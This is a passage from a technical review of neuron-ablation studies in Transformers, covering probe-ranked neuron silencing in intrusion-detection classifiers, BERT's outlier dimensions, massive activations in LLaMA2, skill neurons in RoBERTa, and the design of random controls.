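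The results for random noise in the input are too inconsistent to use. According to the paper's text, BigBird holds steady until the noise strength reaches about 0.6, then loses more than half its score, and is close to failure at 0.8. In the table, however, its score stays at 0.8306 at strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. BERT and DistilBERT have identical scores in the table (0.6081, 0.6081 and 0.5214) despite having different baselines. BERT's row is probably a copying error, since 0.6081 is DistilBERT's baseline. Longformer drops to 0.0344 at the highest strength, the score of a model that gives the same answer for every input.

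FGSM produced a steady decline in all four models. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the F1 scores were 0.512 for BERT, 0.501 for DistilBERT, 0.731 for BigBird and 0.770 for Longformer. At 0.50, the strongest setting, they were 0.302, 0.280, 0.481 and 0.541. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues list declines of 11% to 23% relative to the baseline, but the declines at the strongest setting, calculated from their own baselines, are much larger: 56% for BERT, 54% for DistilBERT, 42% for BigBird and 37% for Longformer.

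### Pushing predictions towards a class

Unlike silencing, which ignores the class a neuron favours, the logit bias and the output-layer edits push predictions towards a chosen class, and some of them changed many predictions. With a bias of 8 in favour of "normal", Longformer classified 52% of the logs as normal, BERT 40%, BigBird 36% and DistilBERT 18%. Letting malware pass as normal activity is the most damaging error for an intrusion detector. In BigBird, the logs that switched to "normal" came mainly from TheTick and Bashlite.

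Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues use these percentages to compare how well the models separate the classes, but models differ in the overall scale of their logits. A log's label changes if its winning logit leads the logit for "normal" by less than 8. Doubling all of a model's logits would double every lead, so the model would appear more robust even though its ordinary predictions would not change. This may explain DistilBERT's resistance. Scaling the bias to each model's typical lead would make the comparison fairer.

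Edits to the output layer had very uneven effects. The balanced push sent 76% of BigBird's predictions to the target class and cut its F1 to 0.313. Longformer kept an F1 of 0.807, and not one additional log moved to the target. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues infer that Longformer's output weights are less aligned with the neurons the probe selects. The algebra suggests something more mundane. Adding $\Delta$ to the target's weights for the coordinates in $S$ raises its logit by

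$$\Delta \sum_{j \in S} h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of coordinate $j$. If positive and negative activations in $S$ cancel, the push does nothing, and if their sum is negative it works against the target. An attacker would choose the sign of each edit to match the activation. So Longformer withstood this particular edit, which is a weaker finding than resistance to edits of its output layer in general.

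The bias-only edit was the mildest. BigBird kept an F1 of 0.806, and the emotion classifier scored 0.865 against a baseline of 0.860. BERT's results were identical under the balanced, suppression and bias-only edits, each of which moved one of 44 predictions to the target. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues nonetheless describe its response to the balanced push as moderate drift. On the emotion task, a balanced push lowered the F1 to 0.788, and a larger unbalanced push that also suppressed one class lowered it to 0.492.

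### What the results support

The clearest finding is that silencing many neurons severely reduces performance. BigBird and Longformer lose a large part of their performance once half of their ranked neurons are silenced, and the emotion classifier loses most of its performance at 60%. Almost any network would eventually fail if enough neurons were silenced, so we can learn little from this finding about how these models store information.

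The results for light silencing are more informative. Silencing the 460 neurons that the probe ranked highest in BERT, or the same share in BigBird and Longformer, caused no detectable loss on about 50 logs. This suggests that the highest-ranked neurons do not include a small group that the models depend on, but there may be such a group among the lower-ranked neurons. As described in the comparison with pruning, disabling two coordinates throughout BERT-base halved its score on a sentence-similarity task, and a probe would not necessarily rank such coordinates highly.

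Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They often have to silence a large fraction of the neurons to match the effect of a simple change to the input, which they take as a sign of robustness to local damage. They concede that recording only the [CLS] vector leaves out the other tokens and the attention between them. Using a linear probe also assumes that a linear classifier can roughly separate the classes, and they accept that another ranking method could change the order and the sensitivities. They also call for broader datasets and more architectures.

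## Outlier dimensions: two coordinates whose removal damages BERT

SYNAPSE's gradual curves don't rule out that removing a few low-ranked neurons could make a classifier fail. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues found such neurons in BERT-base. When they set 48 of its 110 million parameters to zero, all belonging to coordinates 308 and 381 of the hidden state, the model's scores on standard language tasks fell by up to 44 points out of 100. Earlier pruning studies had removed 30% to 40% of the weights of such models without much loss, so BERT had seemed hard to damage. Later work has confirmed the effect, but researchers still disagree about its cause.

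### Finding the two coordinates

The LayerNorm at the end of each BERT layer has a learned scale $\gamma_j$ and a learned bias $\beta_j$ for every coordinate $j$. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both parameters are unusual. Write $\bar\gamma$ and $s_\gamma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the 768 scales in one layer, and $\bar\beta$ and $s_\beta$ for those of the biases. A coordinate stands out in that layer if

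$$|\gamma_j-\bar\gamma| \ge 3s_\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad |\beta_j-\bar\beta| \ge 3s_\beta.$$

An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate that stands out in at least half of the layers. Going by the parameter values in the paper, coordinate 308 meets both conditions in eight of the 12 layers and coordinate 381 in seven.

An outlier in this sense need not have a large scale. In layer 11, the scales average 0.817 with a standard deviation of 0.062. Coordinate 308 has the largest scale, 1.671, but coordinate 381 has the third smallest, 0.185. Coordinate 381 stands out because its bias is 1.234, while the average bias is close to zero.

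The positions 308 and 381 have no special meaning. Google and Hugging Face distribute versions of BERT-base whose outliers are at different coordinates. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found outliers at 218 and 674 in another BERT-base, trained from a different random start. Kovaleva and colleagues relaxed their outlier thresholds to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and to a third of the layers for BERT-large.

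Puccetti and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier only if removing it also does at least five times the usual damage on a test task, so their outliers are harmful to remove by definition. The original rule uses only the parameters, which makes it a fairer test of whether unusual parameters predict damage.

### What happens when they are zero

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled coordinates 308 and 381 by zeroing the scale and bias of each in all 12 layers, 48 numbers in total. BERT's loss on filling in masked words, the task it learns in pre-training, rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling random pairs of other coordinates gave an average loss of 2.31 over 1,000 draws. If the loss is in natural-log units, 2.30 is equivalent to choosing among about 10 equally likely tokens, and 4.53 to choosing among about 93. Disabling 308 alone gave a loss of 3.32 and disabling 381 alone gave 2.44, so disabling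 both raised the loss by almost twice the sum of the separate increases.

Large parameters alone do not explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest scales in the whole model along with their biases, also 48 numbers, the loss rose only to 2.74. Zeroing the 24 largest biases and their scales gave 3.42, but that comparison is confounded because the largest bias in eight of the 12 layers belongs to coordinate 308 or 381. Disabling the two coordinates in only the first or only the last layer did little harm. The damage comes from losing the same coordinate in many layers at once. A ranking that lists each layer's neurons separately, as SYNAPSE's does, will rarely produce that combination.

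The classifiers also performed worse with the coordinates disabled. Kovaleva and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT-base on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. The table gives the change in score on a 100-point scale. For STS-B and CoLA, the score is a correlation rather than an accuracy.

| Task | Intact | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both | Without a random pair | Both disabled before fine-tuning |
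|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
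| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| RTE (entailment, small dataset) | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

The two coordinates matter for different tasks. Removing 308 lowers the STS-B score five times as much as removing 381, but 381 is the important one for MNLI and CoLA. Masked-word prediction depends more on 308, so the pre-training loss would be a poor guide to which coordinate a fine-tuned classifier needs.

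On SST-2, removing either coordinate alone reduces BERT's performance slightly, while removing both reduces it much more. Each coordinate can apparently compensate for the other's removal, so testing one neuron at a time would have missed most of BERT's dependence on the pair.

Kovaleva and colleagues used the same initialisation throughout, so their results don't show how much the effect varies between fine-tuning runs. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment over five runs. Removing the two coordinates lowered the average score from 84.5 to 58.4 on MNLI, from 92.8 to 76.0 on SST-2, and from 89.0 to 35.7 on STS-B, while removing random pairs changed these scores by at most 0.1. The effect is therefore well established, but its exact size is uncertain on STS-B and MRPC, where the standard deviations after removal were 15 and 16 points, compared with about 3 on MNLI.

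### Disabling before fine-tuning

When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, scores fell by at most 2.9 points on any task. The average drop in their table is about 1.5 points, although they give 1.1 in the text. Disabling only one coordinate had more erratic effects on RTE, where disabling 308 lowered the score by 5.1 points and disabling 381 raised it by 4.0. RTE scores are noisy even for intact models, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points over five runs by Puccetti and colleagues.

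On every task, therefore, as on STS-B, the trained classifier relies on these two coordinates even though the architecture does not need them. The recovery is not very surprising, since BERT can learn GLUE tasks fairly well even from random weights. For the same reason, the recovery does not show that fine-tuning rebuilt whatever function the two coordinates had served.

Retraining does not always undo the damage, as Chen, Yin and colleagues found in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026). They studied convolutional networks rather than Transformers, and their "neuron" is a single weight. They sorted a network's weights by absolute size, then held one tenth of them at zero while retraining the rest for 20 passes through the data. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard image networks, recovered from losing any tenth except the one with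 the largest weights. Without those weights, their accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. (The abstract reports a smaller drop, to 10% to 20% below the baseline.) The lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing other parts of the top tenth.

Chen and colleagues report no margins of error, and they accept that zeroing the largest weights may leave the network with too little capacity to retrain successfully. They also rank the weights of all layers together, so most of the critical band could lie in one small layer, where zeroing it could block the signal to later layers. Counting the zeroed weights in each layer would show whether the band is concentrated this way. Even so, the experiment shows why both kinds of test are useful. Two coordinates in BERT that looked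 vital after training proved replaceable, while a small group of weights in the ResNets did not.

### Lost information or an extreme value

Because Kovaleva and colleagues replaced the outlier coordinates with zero, the damage could come from an unusual value rather than from lost information. To separate the two, split a neuron's activation into its average and the part that varies:

$$h_j(x) = m_j + d_j(x)$$

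Zero ablation removes both the constant $m_j$ and the input-dependent term $d_j(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $d_j(x)$. If mean ablation does no harm, the model needs the constant but not the neuron's information about the input.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, made this comparison in LLaMA2, a family of decoder models, which generate text one token at a time. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the largest activation averages about 2,557, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. Sun and colleagues call an activation *massive* if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. A typical text produces four massive activations in this model, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

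Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
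|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations caused no loss. The model works just as well when the massive activations are the same for every input (last row), so they act as constants, much like the bias terms in an ordinary layer. Without this second test, a researcher would have concluded that the massive activations carry vital information.

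The same pattern appears in the image encoder of CLIP, which matches images with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with a caption for each class. Zeroing the encoder's two largest massive activations sharply reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, while setting them to their means made almost no difference.

Coordinates 308 and 381 differ from massive activations, so they are not necessarily constants too. A massive activation is a single number at one of a few tokens, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values at BERT's outlier coordinates for up to 95% of tokens. LLaMA2 also has coordinates that are large at many tokens, 10 in the 7B version and 25 in the 13B version, but Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in them.

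A small change to the original edit would test directly whether the damage to BERT comes from losing a coordinate's average value or its variation between tokens. With $\gamma_j$ at zero, LayerNorm outputs $\beta_j$ for that coordinate at every token, so setting $\beta_j$ to the coordinate's average output instead of zero would turn the edit into mean ablation. Kovaleva and colleagues and Puccetti and colleagues compare the outliers with random coordinates, which does not separate the two effects. The parameters make it plausible that coordinate 381 acts as a constant in at least some layers. In layer 11, its small scale shrinks variation between tokens, and its bias adds 1.234 at every token.

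Removing a large constant can also do harm through the next LayerNorm. Suppose one coordinate is always 20 and the other 767 have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The variance over all 768 is then about 1.5. If the large coordinate is set to zero, the variance falls to about 1, and the next normalization makes every other coordinate 23% larger. Later layers would then receive altered values in every coordinate, even though the large one carried no information about the input.

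There is some evidence that outlier coordinates also carry information. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) fine-tuned several models, took the highest-variance outlier coordinate in each, and searched for the best rule for classifying inputs from that number alone. On QNLI, the rule performed 22.66% worse than the full model for BERT, 3.42% worse for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and 2.16% worse for the decoder GPT-2. BERT normally scores about 91 on this two-class task, so its single coordinate still beat guessing by a wide margin. This coordinate is therefore unlikely to be a pure constant, at least after fine-tuning. The result does not show how much of the damage from zeroing comes from losing that information, since a classifier may not use all the information a neuron carries.

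### Word frequency and attention

Puccetti and colleagues give the most detailed account of what coordinates 308 and 381 do in BERT. They estimated how often each token occurs in BERT's training text, then compared this with the size of the outlier coordinates when BERT reads that token. The correlation was much higher than for random coordinates. For 381, it was strongest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also did the most damage. The match is worse for 308, whose correlation was strong in the early layers but whose removal did the most damage near the end of the network.

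Attention may link word frequency to the damage. Many of BERT's attention heads make most tokens attend to [CLS], the separator [SEP], or punctuation, all of which are very common. This pattern appears as vertical stripes in a plot of attention weights. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled both coordinates, the stripes vanished from layer 10 in the example they plotted. Across 1,500 sequences from WikiText, tokens with large values at the outlier coordinates tended to receive more attention. The classifier might therefore fail because its heads can no longer focus on the special tokens, but Puccetti and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis.

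To test whether frequency causes the outliers, they pre-trained three copies of BERT-medium, an eight-layer model, from the same initial weights on differently prepared text. These are the accuracies on MNLI:

| Training text | Intact | Most damaging outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| [SEP] only after every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| [SEP] after every sentence, with many common tokens swapped for rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

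Making common tokens less common cut the damage from 12.7 points to 2.4, as the frequency account predicts. It also produced a worse model, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the reduction, and one model per condition is weak evidence. The middle row is evidence against any explanation that relies on [SEP] alone, because the text in that condition had about a tenth as many separators, yet its model developed the most damaging outlier of the three. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single damaging outlier may depend on it more.

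Results from models of other kinds of input are mixed. In a vision Transformer, disabling two outliers lowered accuracy on the 100-class image set CIFAR-100 from 92.5% to 84.9%, while disabling random pairs lowered it only to 92.4%. On the easier CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or in the audio model Wav2Vec, and attribute this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But the vision Transformer has outliers even though it reads patches of pixels and has no vocabulary, so word frequency can't be the whole explanation.

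### Outliers in decoder models

More recent explanations come mainly from decoder models, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier ones, so they may not apply to BERT. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, zeroed between 4 and 38 outlier coordinates in the last layer of eight decoders. Next-word accuracy fell from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, but it barely changed in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing random coordinates never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1%. Without their outliers, most of the decoders predicted common words less often, whereas BERT predicted them more often after Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may account for the difference. The choice of layers could also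 matter, since Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer and Puccetti and colleagues changed all of them.

Several explanations of massive activations start from the softmax in attention, which forces each head's weights to sum to one. A head must therefore attend to something even when it has no useful output to add. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* that heads in LLaMA2-7B put that attention on tokens with massive activations. Those tokens contribute only small vectors, so the head's output shrinks. On this view, the outliers reduce a head's output depending on the context, whereas Sun and colleagues describe them as fixed biases.

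Both views imply that the outliers serve a function, which another mechanism could perhaps serve instead. Sun and colleagues added learned attention biases to a small GPT-2, and it performed equally well without developing massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) split the residual stream of small decoders into a scratchpad and a protected channel from which the model reads its answer. The protected channel still developed its own outliers, which suggests that they don't arise only because one stream has to serve both purposes. In the larger model, with 290 million parameters, the outlier was smaller than in a standard model but more concentrated on the first token. Together, the two experiments suggest that these models need the function the outliers serve but may not need the outliers themselves.

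Chance during training seems to determine which coordinates become outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of the decoder Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The copies had none of their three largest outliers in common.

McClendon and colleagues also show that a random control can mislead when it doesn't match the size of the change being tested. They enlarged an outlier in a small model and continued training, which removed 73% of the excess. Training removed only about 20% when they enlarged a random ordinary coordinate, but 71% when they enlarged 16 large coordinates together to match the change in the vector's overall size. The effect therefore depended on the size of the change, not on the outlier's identity. The BERT experiments have the same problem, because zeroing an ordinary coordinate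 is a much smaller change than zeroing one with extreme values. A size-matched control, which moves random coordinates by the same total distance, would show how much of the damage to BERT any change of that size would cause.

Massive activations remain common in newer models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 20 of 24 recent open checkpoints. The largest, in a version of Gemma 3, was 696,320. Replacing an activation of this size with zero is an extreme change.

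#### Collapse from a few neurons

Zeroing very few neurons can disable even large decoders. In GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six increased perplexity more than 300-fold. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for such small groups of neurons in 21 decoders with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to each model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

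Zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely damage a model. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three raised perplexity on WikiText from about 10 to 22,400. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three raised it from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. The abstract attributes this rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but the results table lists it under Gemma-7B. Zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons in three of the largest models raised perplexity only gradually.

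The collapse often occurs only when the whole group is zeroed. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical neurons, and zeroing all of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million. Zeroing any three left it below 25, so one remaining neuron is nearly enough to keep the model working. Dimensions 308 and 381 compensate for each other in a similar but weaker way on film reviews.

Qin and colleagues conclude that these neurons control core language functions. They argue that the neurons are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. That rules out rounding errors, but removing a neuron that supplies a large constant would cause the same collapse at any precision. Their main experiments all replace activations with zero. When Sun and colleagues did this to four activations in LLaMA2, the model's performance collapsed, but replacing the same activations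 with fixed averages did no harm.

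## Skill neurons in RoBERTa and class-specific neurons in an audio encoder

Zeroing BERT's outlier coordinates damages nearly every task. Other researchers have looked for neurons whose loss would harm only one task or class. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) reported such neurons in RoBERTa-base and called them *skill neurons*. A February 2026 study searched for similar neurons in an audio encoder. In both studies, disturbing the selected neurons did more damage than disturbing random ones, but that comparison rules out fewer explanations than it seems to.

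### Neurons that predict the label

RoBERTa-base has the same layout as BERT-base, with 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Wang and colleagues adapted it with *prompt tuning*, which puts extra vectors (127 here) in front of the input and trains only those, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The model classifies an input by filling a masked position with a word such as "Positive" or "Negative".

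Wang and colleagues then recorded every feed-forward neuron at the positions of the learned vectors, which they treat as extra tokens. For neuron $n$ and prompt token $p$, the baseline $b(n,p)$ is the neuron's average activation over the training set. If the activation on a new input is above the baseline, the neuron counts as predicting label 1, and otherwise label 0. $\mathrm{Acc}(n,p)$ is the share of validation inputs on which this prediction is right. A neuron that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, so the score uses whichever of $\mathrm{Acc}$ and $1-\mathrm{Acc}$ is larger. The *predictivity* of a neuron takes its best prompt token and averages over five separately trained prompts $P_1,\dots,P_5$:

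$$\mathrm{Pred}(n) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\,\max_{p \in P_k}\,\max\big(\mathrm{Acc}(n,p),\; 1-\mathrm{Acc}(n,p)\big)$$

Suppose a neuron's baseline on one prompt token is 0.5. On five positive reviews its activations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and on five negative ones they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The rule classifies four of each correctly, so the accuracy is 0.8. A neuron with the opposite pattern would have an accuracy of 0.2 and also score 0.8. If the first neuron's accuracy is 0.9 on another token of the same prompt, its score for that prompt is 0.9. The score doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, so multiplying them all and the baseline by 1,000 would not change it.

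Wang and colleagues split each three-class task into two yes-or-no questions, took the top neuron for each question, and trained a logistic regression on the two activations. The table compares the accuracy of one neuron, or two for three-class tasks, with that of the whole model. AG News and DBpedia are topic datasets cut down to two topics each.

| Task | Chance | Whole model | Top neurons alone | Top neurons in an untrained model | Whole model with 2% of neurons kept |
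|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50.0 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 52.8 | 89.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 87.6 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 33.3 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 54.3 | 81.0 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 62.7 | 99.8 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 60.9 | 99.0 |

On six of the seven tasks, the top neurons come within about two points of the whole model. On the seventh, which uses tweets, they fall 14 points short, though Wang and colleagues describe the results as comparable on all seven. The best neurons in the untrained model did far worse, even though they were also chosen from 36,864 neurons at 127 positions. This suggests that the top neurons' performance isn't just luck from picking the best of so many candidates.

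The skill neurons seem to exist before any prompt tuning. The best neuron reached 78.1% accuracy on SST-2 with random vectors as the prompt, and 83.3% with a hand-written prompt. The neurons also do more than select an output word. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random words and trained new prompts, the rankings by predictivity had an average correlation of 0.87.

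### Adding noise in order of predictivity

A neuron's predictivity, like a linear probe, doesn't show whether the model uses that neuron. So Wang and colleagues added normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to a growing share of the neurons while the model ran. They did five trials in descending order of predictivity and five in random order. On tweets, accuracy fell much faster when they perturbed the most predictive neurons first, and the other six tasks showed the same pattern.

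They also perturbed the model on one task in the order of predictivity for another. If $A_s(p)$ is the accuracy on the evaluation task after adding noise to the top share $p$ of neurons for source task $s$, the *importance* of the source task's neurons is the area between two curves:

$$I(s) = \int \big(A_{\text{random}}(p) - A_s(p)\big)\,dp$$

For example, suppose the intact model scores 70%. With noise in half the neurons, it scores 60% if they are perturbed in random order and 45% if the most predictive are perturbed first. With noise in all of them, it scores 35% in both cases. The gap goes from 0 to 15 points and back to 0, so if the curves are straight between these measurements, the area between them is 7.5 points.

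Adding noise to the top neurons for a similar task reduced accuracy more than adding it to those for an unrelated task. Accuracy on tweets, for instance, fell much further with noise in the top neurons for film reviews than in those for topics or sentence pairs. Wang and colleagues rescaled the importances for each evaluation task to mean zero and standard deviation one. This keeps the order of the source tasks but hides whether perturbing an unrelated task's neurons reduced accuracy more than perturbing random ones.

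This comparison between tasks is better evidence than the comparison with random neurons. The topic neurons came from the same selection procedure and received the same noise, so they should share any general features of highly predictive neurons, such as depth. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, found predictive neurons mostly in the upper layers, whereas a random draw covers all layers equally.

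The last column of the table comes from a pruning experiment. In the top nine layers, Wang and colleagues kept the 2% of neurons with the highest predictivity and fixed the others at their baseline activations, which is a form of mean ablation. Accuracy fell by at most 6.8 points. But they measured this after training prompts on the pruned model, so the prompts could adapt to the pruning, and they report no comparison with keeping a random 2% of neurons.

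Ackermann and Ohmer later replicated the finding in RoBERTa, extended it to T5's encoder, and examined the neurons on adversarial inputs. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) built on the method by looking for neurons whose activations correlate with auxiliary metrics on tasks such as arithmetic.

### Class-specific neurons in an audio encoder

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied a 12-layer vision Transformer with 3,072 feed-forward neurons per layer. The encoder had been trained without labels to predict masked parts of audio recordings. To classify sounds, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output.

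Their selection rule starts from how often a neuron fires, meaning that its activation is above zero. Let $P_c$ be the share of recordings in class $c$ on which the neuron fires, and divide each $P_c$ by the sum over all classes to get $\tilde P_c$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_c \tilde P_c \log \tilde P_c$$

is low if the firing is concentrated in a few classes. With ten music genres, a neuron that fires equally often on all of them has an entropy of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. One that fires on 90% of classical and 90% of jazz recordings, and on nothing else, has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Kawamura and colleagues discarded the 5% of neurons that fired least, kept those in the lowest 1% by entropy, and then took the top 5% by how often they fired for a class. (For two datasets of general sounds they used the lowest 2%.) This gave an average of 70 neurons per genre in the music dataset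 GTZAN and 172 per emotion in CREMA-D, a set of acted speech.

Some classes shared neurons, especially classical with jazz, and anger with happiness. Kawamura and colleagues set these shared neurons to zero while the model ran and compared the result with zeroing an equal number of random neurons:

| Neurons set to zero | Effect of the selected neurons | Effect of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 26 shared by classical and jazz | accuracy on country and pop rose | none |
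| 22 shared by anger and happiness | accuracy on anger and happiness fell, other emotions changed little | smaller and scattered |

The speech result is as expected if the 22 neurons, 0.06% of the total, help the classifier recognise anger and happiness. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond to high arousal, which both emotions share.

The music result is harder to interpret because the effect was a gain for two genres outside the target. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model had relied too much on the 26 neurons. If these neurons push recordings towards classical and jazz, removing them could return some misclassified country and pop songs to the right genre. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* describes two earlier studies of image networks that also found that ablating neurons specific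 to one class can help an unrelated class. But GTZAN has only 100 recordings per genre, so a few songs can change a genre's accuracy by several points. The intact model also classified all classical and jazz recordings correctly, so its confidence in these genres could drop a long way before any answer changed. Measuring the change in their logits would be a more sensitive test.

### What a random control leaves open

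The largest contrast between selected and random neurons comes from image classifiers. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from neurons whose activation on a given image ranks in the top 1% across all images. From each one they trace a *circuit*, a set of connected neurons in successive layers. A neuron in the next layer joins if its activation falls sharply when they zero the earlier neuron, and if the two respond strongly to many of the same images. They then zero all the neurons in an image's circuits, or the same number of random neurons. These are the accuracies for three Transformers:

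| | ViT | Swin-T | CLIP-ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 76.61 | 81.92 | 62.19 | 73.57 |
| Random neurons zeroed | 77.19 | 81.34 | 59.75 | 72.76 |
| Circuit neurons zeroed | 58.47 | 36.92 | 23.78 | 39.72 |

Zeroing the circuits caused an average drop of 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for random neurons. A gap this large shows that the number of zeroed neurons does not explain the damage and that the rule selects neurons that matter more than most, but it doesn't show why they matter. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits encode the concepts in the image. Their rule also favours neurons that are unusually active on that image, so zeroing them is a larger change than zeroing random ones, as with BERT's outliers.

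The feed-forward equation makes the difference in size explicit. If $v_i$ is the column of $W_2$ that carries neuron $i$'s activation $h_i$ back to the residual stream, zeroing a set $S$ of neurons in one layer changes the block's output by

$$\Delta = -\sum_{i \in S} h_i\, v_i.$$

Suppose the selected neurons have activations around 2 and random ones around 0.1, and all the $v_i$ have the same length and point in unrelated directions. The length of $\Delta$ then grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so a random set would need 400 times as many neurons to change the output by the same amount.

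Which property to match depends on the intervention. For a neuron with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average squared change in its activation is:

- $m^2 + s^2$ under zero ablation
- $s^2$ under mean ablation
- $2s^2$ under resample ablation, if the two inputs are independent
- $\sigma^2$ under added noise with standard deviation $\sigma$

For mean ablation, the random control neurons need a variance similar to that of the selected neurons. For zero ablation, they need a similar mean as well. Otherwise, ablation may change the activations of the two groups by different amounts. The noise test on RoBERTa avoids this problem by adding noise of the same size to every neuron, although neurons with longer output vectors $v_i$ still pass more of it on. The audio study has the problem because its selected neurons fire often for their class, while a random draw may include many rarely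 active neurons whose activations change little when set to zero.

Recent studies of decoder models use stricter controls. They test *features*, which are directions in the activations found by a helper network called a sparse autoencoder. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds its control set by adding random features until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as large as that of the tested features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs each feature that responds to a single token with random features of similar activation at the same positions. In the decoder Gemma-2-2B, ablating the single-token features still did more damage than ablating the random ones. The difference was smallest among the features with the lowest activations but remained even there, so activation size probably does not fully explain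 it.

Ablating a selected component can also do more damage than ablating a random one because of the value that replaces it. Some vision Transformers have *register tokens*, extra positions that hold information about the image as a whole. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) zeroed the four registers in a small DINOv3 model, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. Zeroing four random image patches lowered it by at most one point. But accuracy stayed at 62.0% when they gave each image another image's registers. As with LLaMA2's massive activations, the model depends on plausible values rather than information about the particular input, and the random control could not show this.

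### Damage to one class while others stay intact

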